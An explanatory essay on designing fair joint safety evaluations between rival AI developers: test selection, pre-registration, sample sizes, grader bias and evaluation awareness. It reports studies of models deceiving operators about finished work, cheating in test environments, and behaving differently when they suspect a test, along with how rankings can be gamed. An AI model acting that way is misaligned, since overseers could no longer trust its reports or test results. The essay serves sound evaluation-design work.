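Violations of the condition about other models would matter most to rival developers. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by average position, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. A developer could therefore improve its model's position by proposing a weak third model for comparison. The partners should agree on the list of models as carefully as on the list of tests.

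Arrow's result assumes that the measures could rank the models in any way, but real rankings are often more orderly. For example, majority voting works if the partners can line up the models so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined. Developers can check their own results for it, but they cannot assume they will find it.

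### Seven ways to pick

Suppose Alder and Birch have nine candidate tests and time to run three. The tests are numbered from the one that most favors Alder's model to the one that most favors Birch's, and both developers know the order. Each wants its own model to look good.

| Rule | Tests the partners end up with |
|---|---|
| Only tests that both accept | 5, if each refuses the four it likes least |
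| Everything either side wants | All nine, and as many more as either can write |
| Alternating picks | 1, 9 and 2 if Alder starts; 9, 1 and 8 if Birch starts |
| Three vetoes each | 4, 5 and 6 |
| One side divides the list into three groups of three and the other takes one from each | 3, 6 and 9 if Alder divides; 1, 4 and 7 if Birch divides |
| Random draw | Any three |
| A third party nominates | Whatever the third party considers important |

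Requiring both developers to accept each test is the easiest rule to abuse, because either one can refuse any test its own model would fail. If both do this, the only tests left are ones that both models would pass.

Including every test rewards whoever writes the most. In the example with eight misuse tests and four autonomy tests, Y was worse. If Birch adds eight more autonomy tests, misuse has only 40% of the weight, and X becomes worse, failing 22% to Y's 17.2%. Alder can respond with more misuse tests, and because an AI model can write many variations of a test with little effort, this could continue indefinitely.

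#### Alternating picks

American courts have long experience with letting each side choose cases for trial. When thousands of people sue one company over the same product, a judge often holds a few "bellwether" trials to learn what the remaining cases are worth. *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (And Other Creatures)* (Song, 2025) treats this practice as a sampling problem. Lawyers who choose the cases have reason to pick their side's strongest. In litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, the plaintiffs' choices differed significantly from a random sample, though the defendants' did not.

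Asking the parties to choose representative tests may not help much. In litigation against General Motors, the judge asked both sides for representative cases but admitted that the court "cannot police this request", according to a commentary on JD Supra. Plaintiffs can also drop cases the defendant has chosen until one that suits them comes up. A developer could do much the same by finding a technical reason why its model cannot run a particular test. An agreement should therefore specify who chooses the replacement test, and that should not be the developer that withdrew.

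#### Vetoes

Vetoes let each party remove the options it most objects to. This is a sensible way to choose one judge whom neither party considers biased, but it works less well for safety tests, because the test on which a model does worst may be the one that reveals a danger.

People also use vetoes strategically. Arbitration agencies often send both parties a list, let each strike almost half the names and rank the rest, and then appoint the remaining person with the best combined ranking. The rule works well if everyone answers honestly, but a party gains little by striking someone the other side will strike anyway. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight had students play this game for money. Between 26% and 50% answered truthfully, depending on how much the players' preferences conflicted.

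They also tried "shortlisting", in which one party names just over half of the candidates and the other picks from those. It produced fewer bad outcomes (ones that both players could have improved on, or that left a player with something they ranked below their middle choice). When preferences partly overlapped, the share of bad outcomes fell from 9% to 3% in one version of the game and from 21% to 10% in another, but barely changed in a third. The players were students competing for a dollar or less per round. Companies with lawyers would probably be more strategic, which strengthens the case for a rule that works even when people act strategically.

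#### One side divides, the other chooses

In the table, the side that chooses has the advantage. Alder divides the list into 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and Birch takes its preferred test from each group. Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage in *Adversarial Selection* by changing the group sizes. To pick *k* tests from (2*m* + 1)*k*, one side leaves out *m* tests and divides the rest into one group of *m* + 1 and *k* − 1 groups of 2*m* + 1.

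With nine tests and three places, *m* is 1. Alder makes one group of two and two groups of three. Alder knows that Birch will take the worst test for Alder from each group, so it puts 1 and 2 together, then 3–5, then 6–8, and leaves out 9. Birch takes 2, 5 and 8. If Birch divides instead, its groups are 9 and 8, then 7–5, then 4–2, and Alder takes 8, 5 and 2. Either way, the partners get the same three tests, spread evenly along the list.

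Cohen and colleagues prove that no other three tests would match the full list as closely on three standard measures. In their simulation with 972 items, 12 items picked this way were about as representative as 259 picked at random. Needing so few would save a lot of time for developers whose tests take days to run.

The method assumes that both sides know the order of the list. If model Y is unreleased, Birch may have a good idea of how it will do on each test while Alder has none. In such cases, Cohen and colleagues suggest that the informed side divide the list into equal groups and that one test be drawn at random from each. The way Birch divides the list can make the result more or less variable, but it cannot change the expected average result.

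#### Random draws and the list behind them

Nobody can bias a fair random draw, but a small draw can include too many tests of one harm by chance. If the partners draw twelve tests from a large pool that is half misuse and half autonomy, there is a 39% chance of getting at least seven misuse tests. With the failure rates above, Y looks worse if there are at least seven misuse tests and X looks worse if there are fewer, so the ranking would depend on chance. The partners can prevent this by fixing the number of tests for each harm and drawing at random only within each harm.

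Both a random draw and the method of Cohen and colleagues reproduce any bias in the list of candidate tests. If 400 of 420 candidate tests concern biology, a representative sample will be about 95% biology. The partners therefore have to negotiate how many tests to include for each harm before they use either method.

John Nash's theory of bargaining suggests how that negotiation might go. In his solution, two parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose there are twelve places for tests, and Alder values each misuse test at 0.8 and each autonomy test at 0.2, while Birch has the reverse values. With *s* misuse tests, Alder's total is 2.4 + 0.6*s* and Birch's is 9.6 − 0.6*s*. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product is largest at *s* = 6, an even split. But if Birch could run three autonomy tests without Alder, it would have 2.4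 even if the talks failed. The partners would then maximize (2.4 + 0.6*s*)(7.2 − 0.6*s*), which gives four misuse tests and eight autonomy tests. Birch gets more places because it needs the deal less, regardless of which harm is more dangerous. Fixing an even split at the start avoids rewarding this leverage.

#### A third party

An outside nominator has no model to protect, but it has its own priorities and may want to preserve its relationships with developers. The partners could choose the nominator by shortlisting, with Alder naming three of five candidates and Birch picking one of those three. This would at least prevent either developer from installing a nominator that the other ranks near the bottom.

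For most pairs of rival developers, the best arrangement is probably to fix the number of test slots for each harm, reserve some for outsiders, and let each developer fill half of the rest. When there are far more good tests than slots, one developer can divide the tests for each harm into groups and the other can choose between the groups.

### Tests on which the partners expect different results

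Even fairly chosen tests can waste time if everyone already knows how they will turn out. The partners can compare tests by how much they expect to learn from each, similar to how the organizers of the AI-risk project compared forecasting questions. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) traces mutual information, the usual criterion for telling rival theories apart, to work by Box and Hill in 1967.

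Suppose Alder expects model Y to deceive its operator under pressure in a fraction *p* of runs, Birch expects a fraction *q*, and an observer thinks each developer equally likely to be right. The expected information from one run, in bits, is

*I* = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2, where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

*H* measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. The formula takes the observer's uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if they knew which developer was right.

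| Alder expects | Birch expects | Information from one run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.02 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

One run of the test with predictions of 80% and 20% gives about as much evidence as 13 runs of the test with predictions of 15% and 5%. If the model deceives its operator in a single run of the first test, the observer's confidence in Alder's view rises from 50% to 80%.

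Intuition is not always a good guide to which tests are informative. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) calculated the expected information from 933 possible experiments on how people sort objects into categories. The best experiment was expected to provide about 2.5 times as much information as a classic one designed to separate two rival theories, which ranked near the bottom third. Its designers had found an object that the theories would put in different categories, but the predicted difference was small, and the other objects added little information. Developers may similarly be drawn to one dramatic scenario when a dozen less dramatic ones would provide more information.

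Choosing every test this way has two problems. First, a test can be very informative about an unimportant disagreement, such as how often a model apologizes. Second, both developers can be wrong. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) warns that an experiment designed to separate particular hypotheses can be a seriously poor choice if none of them is close to the truth. If Alder and Birch both expect model Y to refuse all requests about pathogens, the formula gives a test of those refusals a value of zero, but they should certainly run it. They could reserve some places for tests where a surprise would be disastrous, and choose the rest by expected information.

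A related method selects individual questions by how much existing models' answers differ. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the question on which models disagree most is the most informative single question for predicting a model's overall score. On a large general-knowledge benchmark, selecting questions this way reduced the amount of testing by 99.3%, with an average error of about one percentage point. But the method tends to discard questions that every existing model answers the same way, including those that no model has yet failed. A safety evaluator would want to know about the first model to fail one.

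### Tests built to break one model

Rubinstein and colleagues use the score on their selected questions to predict the score on the full benchmark, instead of reporting the raw score, because questions chosen for a special property are not typical. The same caution applies to tests that a developer built by looking for its own model's failures.

Suppose models X and Y each fail 20% of a pool of 1,000 prompts. X has 100 prompts that it always fails, and it fails each of the other 900 one time in nine, by chance. Alder runs X once on the whole pool and keeps the 200 or so prompts that it failed. If the partners then run both models on those prompts, X fails the 100 it always fails and about 11 of the others, or 56%. Y's weaknesses are unrelated to X's, so Y still fails about 20%. X now looks almost three times as bad as Y, though both fail 20% of the full pool.

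X's failure rate was 56% on the second run, rather than 100%, because running it again removed the effect of its bad luck in the first run. The results are still biased because Alder selected the prompts for X's weaknesses. To remove this bias, the partners need new prompts written to the same specification by someone who doesn't try them on either model, and they have to keep every prompt, including the easy ones.

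Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to filter out easy questions from four standard tests, then ran all the models on the remaining questions. A model usually fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter, and it never rose. The rankings also varied considerably between filters, especially with strong models. On one test, most models had scored 80–90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. After that filtering, a few questions could change a model's rank.

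The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. Developers would therefore be most likely to argue over how to grade the safety tests that look hardest. The models in the study were small by current standards, but the bias comes from how the questions were selected, so there is no obvious reason for it to disappear with larger models.

OpenAI says it built some of its tests for GPT-5.5 around cases its existing models handled badly, as it had with the 13 scheming scenarios in the 2025 exchange. It says the error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

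A model may fail so few fresh prompts that the partners need thousands of runs to see a difference. To correct the bias with fewer runs, each developer could contribute the same number of prompts built against its own model. In the example, X would fail 56% of Alder's prompts and 20% of Birch's, while Y would fail 20% and 56%, so the two would tie at 38%. These rates overstate how often both models fail, but the comparison is fair if both developers searched equally hard. Phang and colleagues suggest using several different models as filters, which might reduce the bias against any one of them but would not remove the disputed questions.

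### One score or several

If the partners report misuse and autonomy separately, they do not have to agree on how to weight them. Readers see that X fails 10% of the misuse tests and 30% of the autonomy tests, while Y fails 25% and 12%, and each developer can apply its own thresholds. The partners can still rank some models. For example, a model Z that failed 8% and 10% would be better than both X and Y whatever the weights. X and Y would stay unranked because which one is safer overall depends on the weights. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a study of how to compare optimization algorithms, quotes an earlier warning that the method of combining several rankings into one is "crucial and at the same time highly subjective".

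Separate results are also more useful to someone with a particular purpose. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared choosing a machine-learning method for a new dataset by its average performance over all benchmarks with choosing it by its performance on the most similar benchmark. Using the most similar benchmark led to a better choice for five of eight datasets. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a third of the time, but it fits common sense. A hospital worried about an agent that deceives its staff should look at the autonomy result, since a perfect record on pathogens could offset frequent deception in an overall average.

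There is still a reasonable case for a single score. A developer has to make one decision about whether to release a model, and a regulator may have to make one about whether to allow it. If the partners don't combine the results, somebody else will, probably with less care. Separate results also let each company advertise the ones it likes, much as journalists drew different conclusions from the two reports in 2025. And separate reporting doesn't avoid averaging, because a "misuse" score is itself an average over biology, hacking, fraud and anything else the partners count as misuse.

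The partners can meet most of these concerns by reporting each harm separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. Here they would report that Y is worse if misuse gets more than about 55% of the weight and X is worse if misuse gets less. This gives readers as much of an overall ranking as the evidence supports, without relying on either company's priorities. With three or more harms, a single number is not enough, but the partners could publish the results so that readers can enter their own weights.

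### Objections to equal influence

The rules above are mostly meant to give two developers equal influence, but one developer's priorities may be better founded. Suppose Alder's fear of misuse rests on documented incidents and expert trials, while Birch's fear of autonomy rests on a chain of speculation. Giving each developer half the tests would then take tests away from a documented danger and use them on a speculative one. Equal influence also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their differences, since a company that announces an unusual fear gets tests for it.

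This is a serious objection, but acting on it requires somebody to decide whose fears are better founded. If Alder decides, the evaluation has the problem it was supposed to solve. Talking probably would not settle the question either, since eight weeks of discussion hardly moved the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The two developers can also have equal influence over which tests to run without giving the results equal weight. If Birch's fears are groundless, its tests will probably find little, and Alder will have lost only some computing time and some places on the list.

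The partners can still set a minimum standard by requiring each developer to write down how its test relates to a serious harm and what result would change its mind. A developer whose tests keep finding nothing could lose some of its places in the next round. The partners should make these cuts slowly, because repeated clean results could also mean that the test is too weak or that only later models will pose the danger.

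Another objection is that two companies can treat each other fairly and still fail everyone else. Suppose that neither Alder nor Birch wants to test whether its model encourages self-harm among teenagers, because both would do badly. They can leave the test out under every rule in the table except nomination by a third party. Neither has dominated the other, since both sets of choices lead to the same conclusion. Companies can also omit a risk without bad faith. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it, so the two could plan an evaluation from their own lists and never discuss manipulation.

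The most direct remedy is to give outsiders some of the places. Several US states, including Colorado, Michigan and California, offer a precedent: citizen commissions draw their electoral districts, so that politicians do not choose their own voters. Cohen and colleagues describe how these states select commissioners by combining random draws with vetting by nonpartisan bodies, typically with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans plus a group of independents. Two developers could similarly take five of twelve places each and leave two for outside nominators. The developers could point out factual errors in an outsider's test or object to it in writing, but they could not veto it.

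Two of twelve tests can change a pooled ranking. Suppose Alder brings five misuse tests and Birch brings five autonomy tests. Y ranks worse if the outsiders add two misuse tests, but X ranks worse if they add one of each. Outside seats therefore work best when each harm is reported separately, because an extra test then adds information about one harm without deciding which company ranks higher overall.

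The developers should not choose the outside evaluators, because they could agree on people who will not challenge them. A government institute could draw names from a list of qualified groups, including some that study present harms such as fraud or self-harm and others that study catastrophic risk. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Letting those evaluators choose some of the tests would help. They would also need money, computing power and control over the scoring of their own tests, which Kenya did not have in the government institutes' exercise on agents.

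## Fixing the criteria before the results are known

Once Alder and Birch have agreed on which tests to run, they still have dozens of smaller decisions to make, such as how many times to run each test, which runs to throw out, who grades the answers and how big a difference has to be before it counts. If they made these decisions after seeing the scores, either developer could favor itself, perhaps without noticing. Pre-registration prevents this because the developers record their decisions before anyone knows the results.

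### How much undisclosed choices matter

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one dataset*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that even honest experts may find such variation hard to avoid.

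A 2020 brain-imaging study had a similar result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the design). The teams' conclusions varied, as *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* notes. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) trace part of the variation in such experiments to three pitfalls and suggest ways to avoid them.

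Those analysts all worked with data that others had already collected. People who test AI models also choose the prompts, the settings and the rules for reading an answer, and they can try another combination in seconds. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates toward it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and presented this as a robustness check.

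### The record of pre-registration

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, which journals had accepted before the results were known, with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports contain fewer false positives and leave fewer negative results unpublished. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for riskier hypotheses, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole 52-point gap.

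Registering a plan does not guarantee that researchers follow it or describe it accurately. In 2023 four laboratories published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with John Protzko as project manager, reporting that new findings in social psychology replicated well when researchers used methods such as large samples and pre-registration. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented this as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable. (The center's director, Brian Nosek, led one of the four laboratories.)

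Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then published a critique, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months, according to Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and states that the paper had wrongly claimed that the analyses behind its title were pre-registered.

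The retraction shows that a project can promote pre-registration and still leave its own headline claim unregistered, though it does not show that the individual findings were false. Alder and Birch could make the same mistake if they carefully registered twelve tests but waited until after seeing the results to decide how to combine them into one conclusion about which model is safer.

A vague plan can also cause a dispute, as when the Many Labs 4 team and its critics disagreed about which laboratories were too small to include.

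### AI evaluations that researchers have registered

OpenAI has registered at least one safety evaluation of its own. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they covered 20 kinds of misbehavior and registered three hypotheses.

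They had predicted that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next, but the data did not support this (*p* = 0.66). The data narrowly supported their other prediction, that the forecasts would beat ones based on prompts that earlier models had failed on (*p* = 0.047).

The paper's opening figure instead highlights the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of these, the forecasts did beat the assumption of no change. This is useful, but it was not the registered test, and readers can know that only because a test was registered. Williams and colleagues also disclose that they updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, then froze the forecasts before looking at the production data. A rival developer would reasonably want to know what prompted the update.

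Outside researchers have gone further in restricting their own choices. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a plan and then running it on the next suitable model that any listed company releases. Because that model does not exist yet when the plan is registered, nobody can tune the test to it. They tried this on tasks with no real effect, using settings that had produced a false effect on the latest existing model. In 6 of 7 cases, the false effect disappeared on the next model.

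Chance probably explains part of that success. In one of the two tasks, a false effect meant answering "Day 2" at least 53 times out of 100 when the true rate was 50. A model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would disappear on a second try with any model. Across all the models Thomas and colleagues tested, 73% disappeared in this task. The protocol still works as intended, but fresh test items might give much of the same protection without the wait.

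None of these was a joint evaluation by rival developers, and no such evaluation appears to have used a public pre-registration so far.

### A sample entry

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether the evaluators had a verifiable plan before they built the test, not just before they ran it. Alder and Birch would benefit from planning that early, because the criteria for including a scenario can favor one side as easily as the analysis can. Suppose Alder makes model X and Birch makes model Y. For a single test of deception, they might register the following plan.

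| Item | What the partners register |
|---|---|
| Question | Do X and Y differ in how often they give their operator a false account of finished work? |
| Models and access | X build 4.2 and Y build 7.1, with outside safeguards off and reasoning text visible. Testing stops if the server returns any other build |
| Set-up | One shared agent program; 1 million tokens per run; each maker's recommended settings |
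| Elicitation | Each developer may spend 40 staff hours and $20,000 of computing on each model, using practice scenarios only. It logs every prompt it tries |
| Runs | 150 scenarios, 75 from each developer. Each model attempts each scenario 12 times, for 1,800 runs per model. Nobody looks at the scores before the end |
| Grader | A third company's model, with fixed instructions. Two people who do not know which model wrote an answer check 400 answers from each. If the grader's false-alarm rates on X and Y differ by more than 2 points, people grade every run |
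| Exclusions | Software crashes only, with one rerun. A refusal counts as honest. Runs in which the model suspects a test stay in |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 percentage points |
| If Y is worse | Birch delays release until it has a fix. Alder accepts that deception deserves more of its own attention |
| If X is worse | Alder adds monitoring. Birch counts this as support for its training against deception |
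| If they are equal | Birch stops claiming that its training makes Y more honest than X. Alder accepts that X has no advantage either |
| If the result is unclear | Neither cites it as evidence of safety |
| Deviations | Both sign a dated note of each change. A change made after anyone has seen scores makes the affected result exploratory |

Some of these items have precedents. The software for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) checked the model's identifier after every call and aborted if it had changed. Vaccaro's template requires the exact wording of prompts, the version of any AI grader and the rule for refusals. It also includes a question about how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand, because someone who tried fifteen may have registered the one that gave the answer they wanted.

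Each side gets a separate elicitation budget because a developer usually knows how to get the best performance from its own model. If Alder could use only the prompts Birch supplied for Y, Birch could make Y look less capable, or more honest, than it is.

The rule on deviations should take the developers' incentives into account. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used a very strict rule, under which any recorded deviation turned every claim into "descriptive only". When a deviation occurred in its fourth study, the paper followed the rule and gave no verdicts. That strictness is admirable in a single research team but would be risky between rivals, because a developer that expected to lose could cancel the result by causing a trivial deviation. The sample entry therefore downgrades only the affected result, and only if somebody had already seen the scores. A further clause could prevent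 a developer from using its own deviation to escape a bad result.

### How many runs

The calculation that gave about 1,500 runs for telling a 3% deception rate from a 5% one also works here. If X really deceives its operator in 3% of runs and Y in 6%, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.03² ≈ 745

independent runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

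Runs of the same scenario are not independent, however. A model that lies once about a failed software test will probably do so again when it is given the same failed test. If each scenario gets *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the partners have to multiply the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 12 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.1, that factor is 2.1, so they need about 1,565 runs per model, which is fewer than the 1,800 in the sample entry.

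Results from *k* scenarios provide at most as much information as *k*/ρ independent runs, however many times the partners run each scenario. Twenty scenarios with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to at most 200 independent runs, far short of 745. Running both models on the same scenarios helps if the scenarios that elicit the behavior from X also tend to elicit it from Y, because some of the variation between scenarios then cancels out. The partners will not know ρ in advance, but they can estimate it from practice scenarios and register the estimate.

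The partners also need a rule for when to stop testing. If Alder checks the scores at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. The partners could instead stop once the estimates are precise enough, which is much safer because the stopping point then depends far less on which model is ahead.

### Claims of no difference

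Developers will often want to report that two models are equally safe, or that a new model is no worse than the old one. A test that finds no significant difference does not establish either claim, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose each model gets 200 independent runs, and model X deceives in 3% of its runs and model Y in 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.8 to 5.8 points. It includes zero, but also a difference nearly twice as large as the one that matters to the partners.

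Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The partners start from the assumption that the models differ by at least the smallest difference that matters, and have to produce evidence against it. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies inside the agreed margin. (This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.) With a margin of 3 points, there are four possible results:

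| 90% interval for Y minus X | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.8 to 1.8 points | Equivalent |
| 1.5 to 5.5 points | Different, and perhaps by enough to matter |
| 0.4 to 1.6 points | Different, but by too little to matter |
| −1.2 to 5.2 points | Unclear |

The last row is the example with 200 runs. Without equivalence testing, the developer of the worse model could call that result "no significant difference" and be technically correct.

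A smaller margin requires more runs. If both models really deceive in 4.5% of runs, the partners need about 820 independent runs per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 7,400 for 1 point. Whoever chooses the margin therefore has a lot of influence. Alder, which worries less about deception, might propose 5 points and declare the models equal after a small test. The safest rule is to adopt the smaller of the two margins or, if that requires too many runs, to publish the interval and let each side apply its own margin.

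A claim that a model never does something needs its own sample-size calculation. If a behavior does not appear in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 745 runs without the behavior, that upper limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 cases in a million conversations. Williams and colleagues registered as their third hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 100,000 conversations without the behavior, even with a grader that missed nothing.

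### Checking the grader in advance

Most joint evaluations will be too large for people to grade every answer, so an AI model will do most of the grading. An overall error rate for this grader is not enough, because the grader can make more errors on one developer's model than on another's. In 2025, OpenAI's grader misread tactful refusals more often when Claude had written them.

Suppose X and Y both deceive in 3% of runs. The grader catches 90% of the real cases for both models, but it also wrongly flags 1% of X's honest answers and 4% of Y's. It then reports 3.7% for X and 6.6% for Y, a difference of almost 3 points that comes only from the grader. If the partners know the error rates, they can correct for them. Let *f* be the share of answers that the grader flags, *a* its false-alarm rate and *s* the share of real cases that it catches. The true rate is then

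(*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*),

which gives 3% for both models. The 400 answers that people check for each model are enough to measure a 4% false-alarm rate to within about 2 points. They would contain only about a dozen real deceptions, too few to estimate *s*, so the partners should add some answers that they already know to be deceptive.

Small changes in format can alter a grader's error rate. Thomas and colleagues had models decide whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified every review correctly when given them one at a time, but attributed 11 to 13 of the 100 to AI when given them in batches of ten. Claude Opus 4.7, released two months later, made no errors in either format. The partners therefore need to measure errors with the exact version and format they will use, and repeat the check if either changes.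 Even a fixed version may be unreliable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a pre-registered study in which AI observers running on shared servers failed a reliability test.

Developers may also suspect that a grader favors models from its own family. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade other models in the GPT-5 series. Any favoritism should apply equally to models from the same company, so it is less of a problem when they are compared only with each other, but it would be a serious problem in a comparison with Claude.

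The partners can check for this by having each side's grader score the same practice answers from both models. Suppose Alder's grader flags 3% of X's answers and 7% of Y's, while Birch's flags 5% of X's and 4% of Y's. If the graders differed only in strictness, they should find roughly the same gap between the models. But Y is 4 points worse than X according to Alder's grader and 1 point better according to Birch's. At least one grader must be treating the two models differently, and the partners can use human grades to find out which.

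The partners can test whether style affects the grader's verdicts by rewriting answers that people have already graded, without changing the content. They might make the answers longer, more apologetic or closer to the other model's usual style. If the verdicts change, the partners need another grader or clearer instructions.

### Models that suspect a test

The tests may measure how a model behaves when it thinks somebody is watching. Models have become much better at noticing when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, November 2025) reported that awareness of testing rose from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.

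A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI writes that such suspicion has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic did little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

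It is not obvious whether tests make models look safer or less safe than they are. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, which means that tests make models look too safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite. When six models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, all of them made worse decisions in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for raised its success rate a lot if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it a lot if the purpose was wrong. For example, an agent that thinks the test is about finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would otherwise respect.

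If Y fails, Birch can say that Y misunderstood the test, and if Y passes, Alder can say that Y recognized it was being tested. Evidence supports both explanations, so the partners should find out beforehand how much awareness of being tested affects results in their own scenarios.

One way is to run some practice scenarios twice, once with an added line about testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Adding it therefore lowered the newer model's cheating rate from about 60% of the older model's to about 13%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covered only one environment, but it shows that a comparison between two models can depend heavily on how obvious the test is. Since Hsu and Arnesen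 found that a test's purpose mattered more than the fact of testing, the partners should also try a line that states the purpose.

If the added line makes no difference, being tested may not affect the model's behavior, or the model may have already detected the test. The partners can distinguish these by measuring how realistic their scenarios are. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and could separate test prompts from real ones. The classifiers also classified existing safety tests as tests. This method requires access to a model's internals, which a rival may not grant. A simpler method is to mix the scenarios with real conversations and ask the model which are which. Alder and Birch could register a ceiling on the model's accuracy, such as 65% where guessing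 gives 50%, and replace scenarios until the model scores below it.

The partners should measure both whether a model can recognise a test when asked and how often it considers the possibility unprompted, since a model that can spot a test may not otherwise think about it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements for four models in a simulated AI laboratory. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it suspects one, since it can do so without writing it down. That limit may become less useful, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

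Williams and colleagues' method avoids most of the problem because it uses real conversations. Models suspected a test about as often as they did in ordinary traffic. In a joint evaluation, the method would normally require giving a rival access to users' conversations, but Williams and colleagues also got useful, though weaker, forecasts from a public collection of chats. Replaying ordinary conversations will not reveal much about rare catastrophes, however, so the partners would still need some invented scenarios.

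The sample entry includes all runs in the main result, even those in which the model voices suspicion. Discarding those runs would be a mistake, because the remaining ones would come mostly from certain scenarios, and perhaps mostly from one model. The partners can separately report the runs in which the model voices no suspicion.

### Surprises

One worry about fixed plans is that the most important finding may be one that nobody planned for. In 2025, OpenAI checked its jailbreak results by hand, apparently in response to the scores. A plan that prohibited this check would have left the results less accurate.

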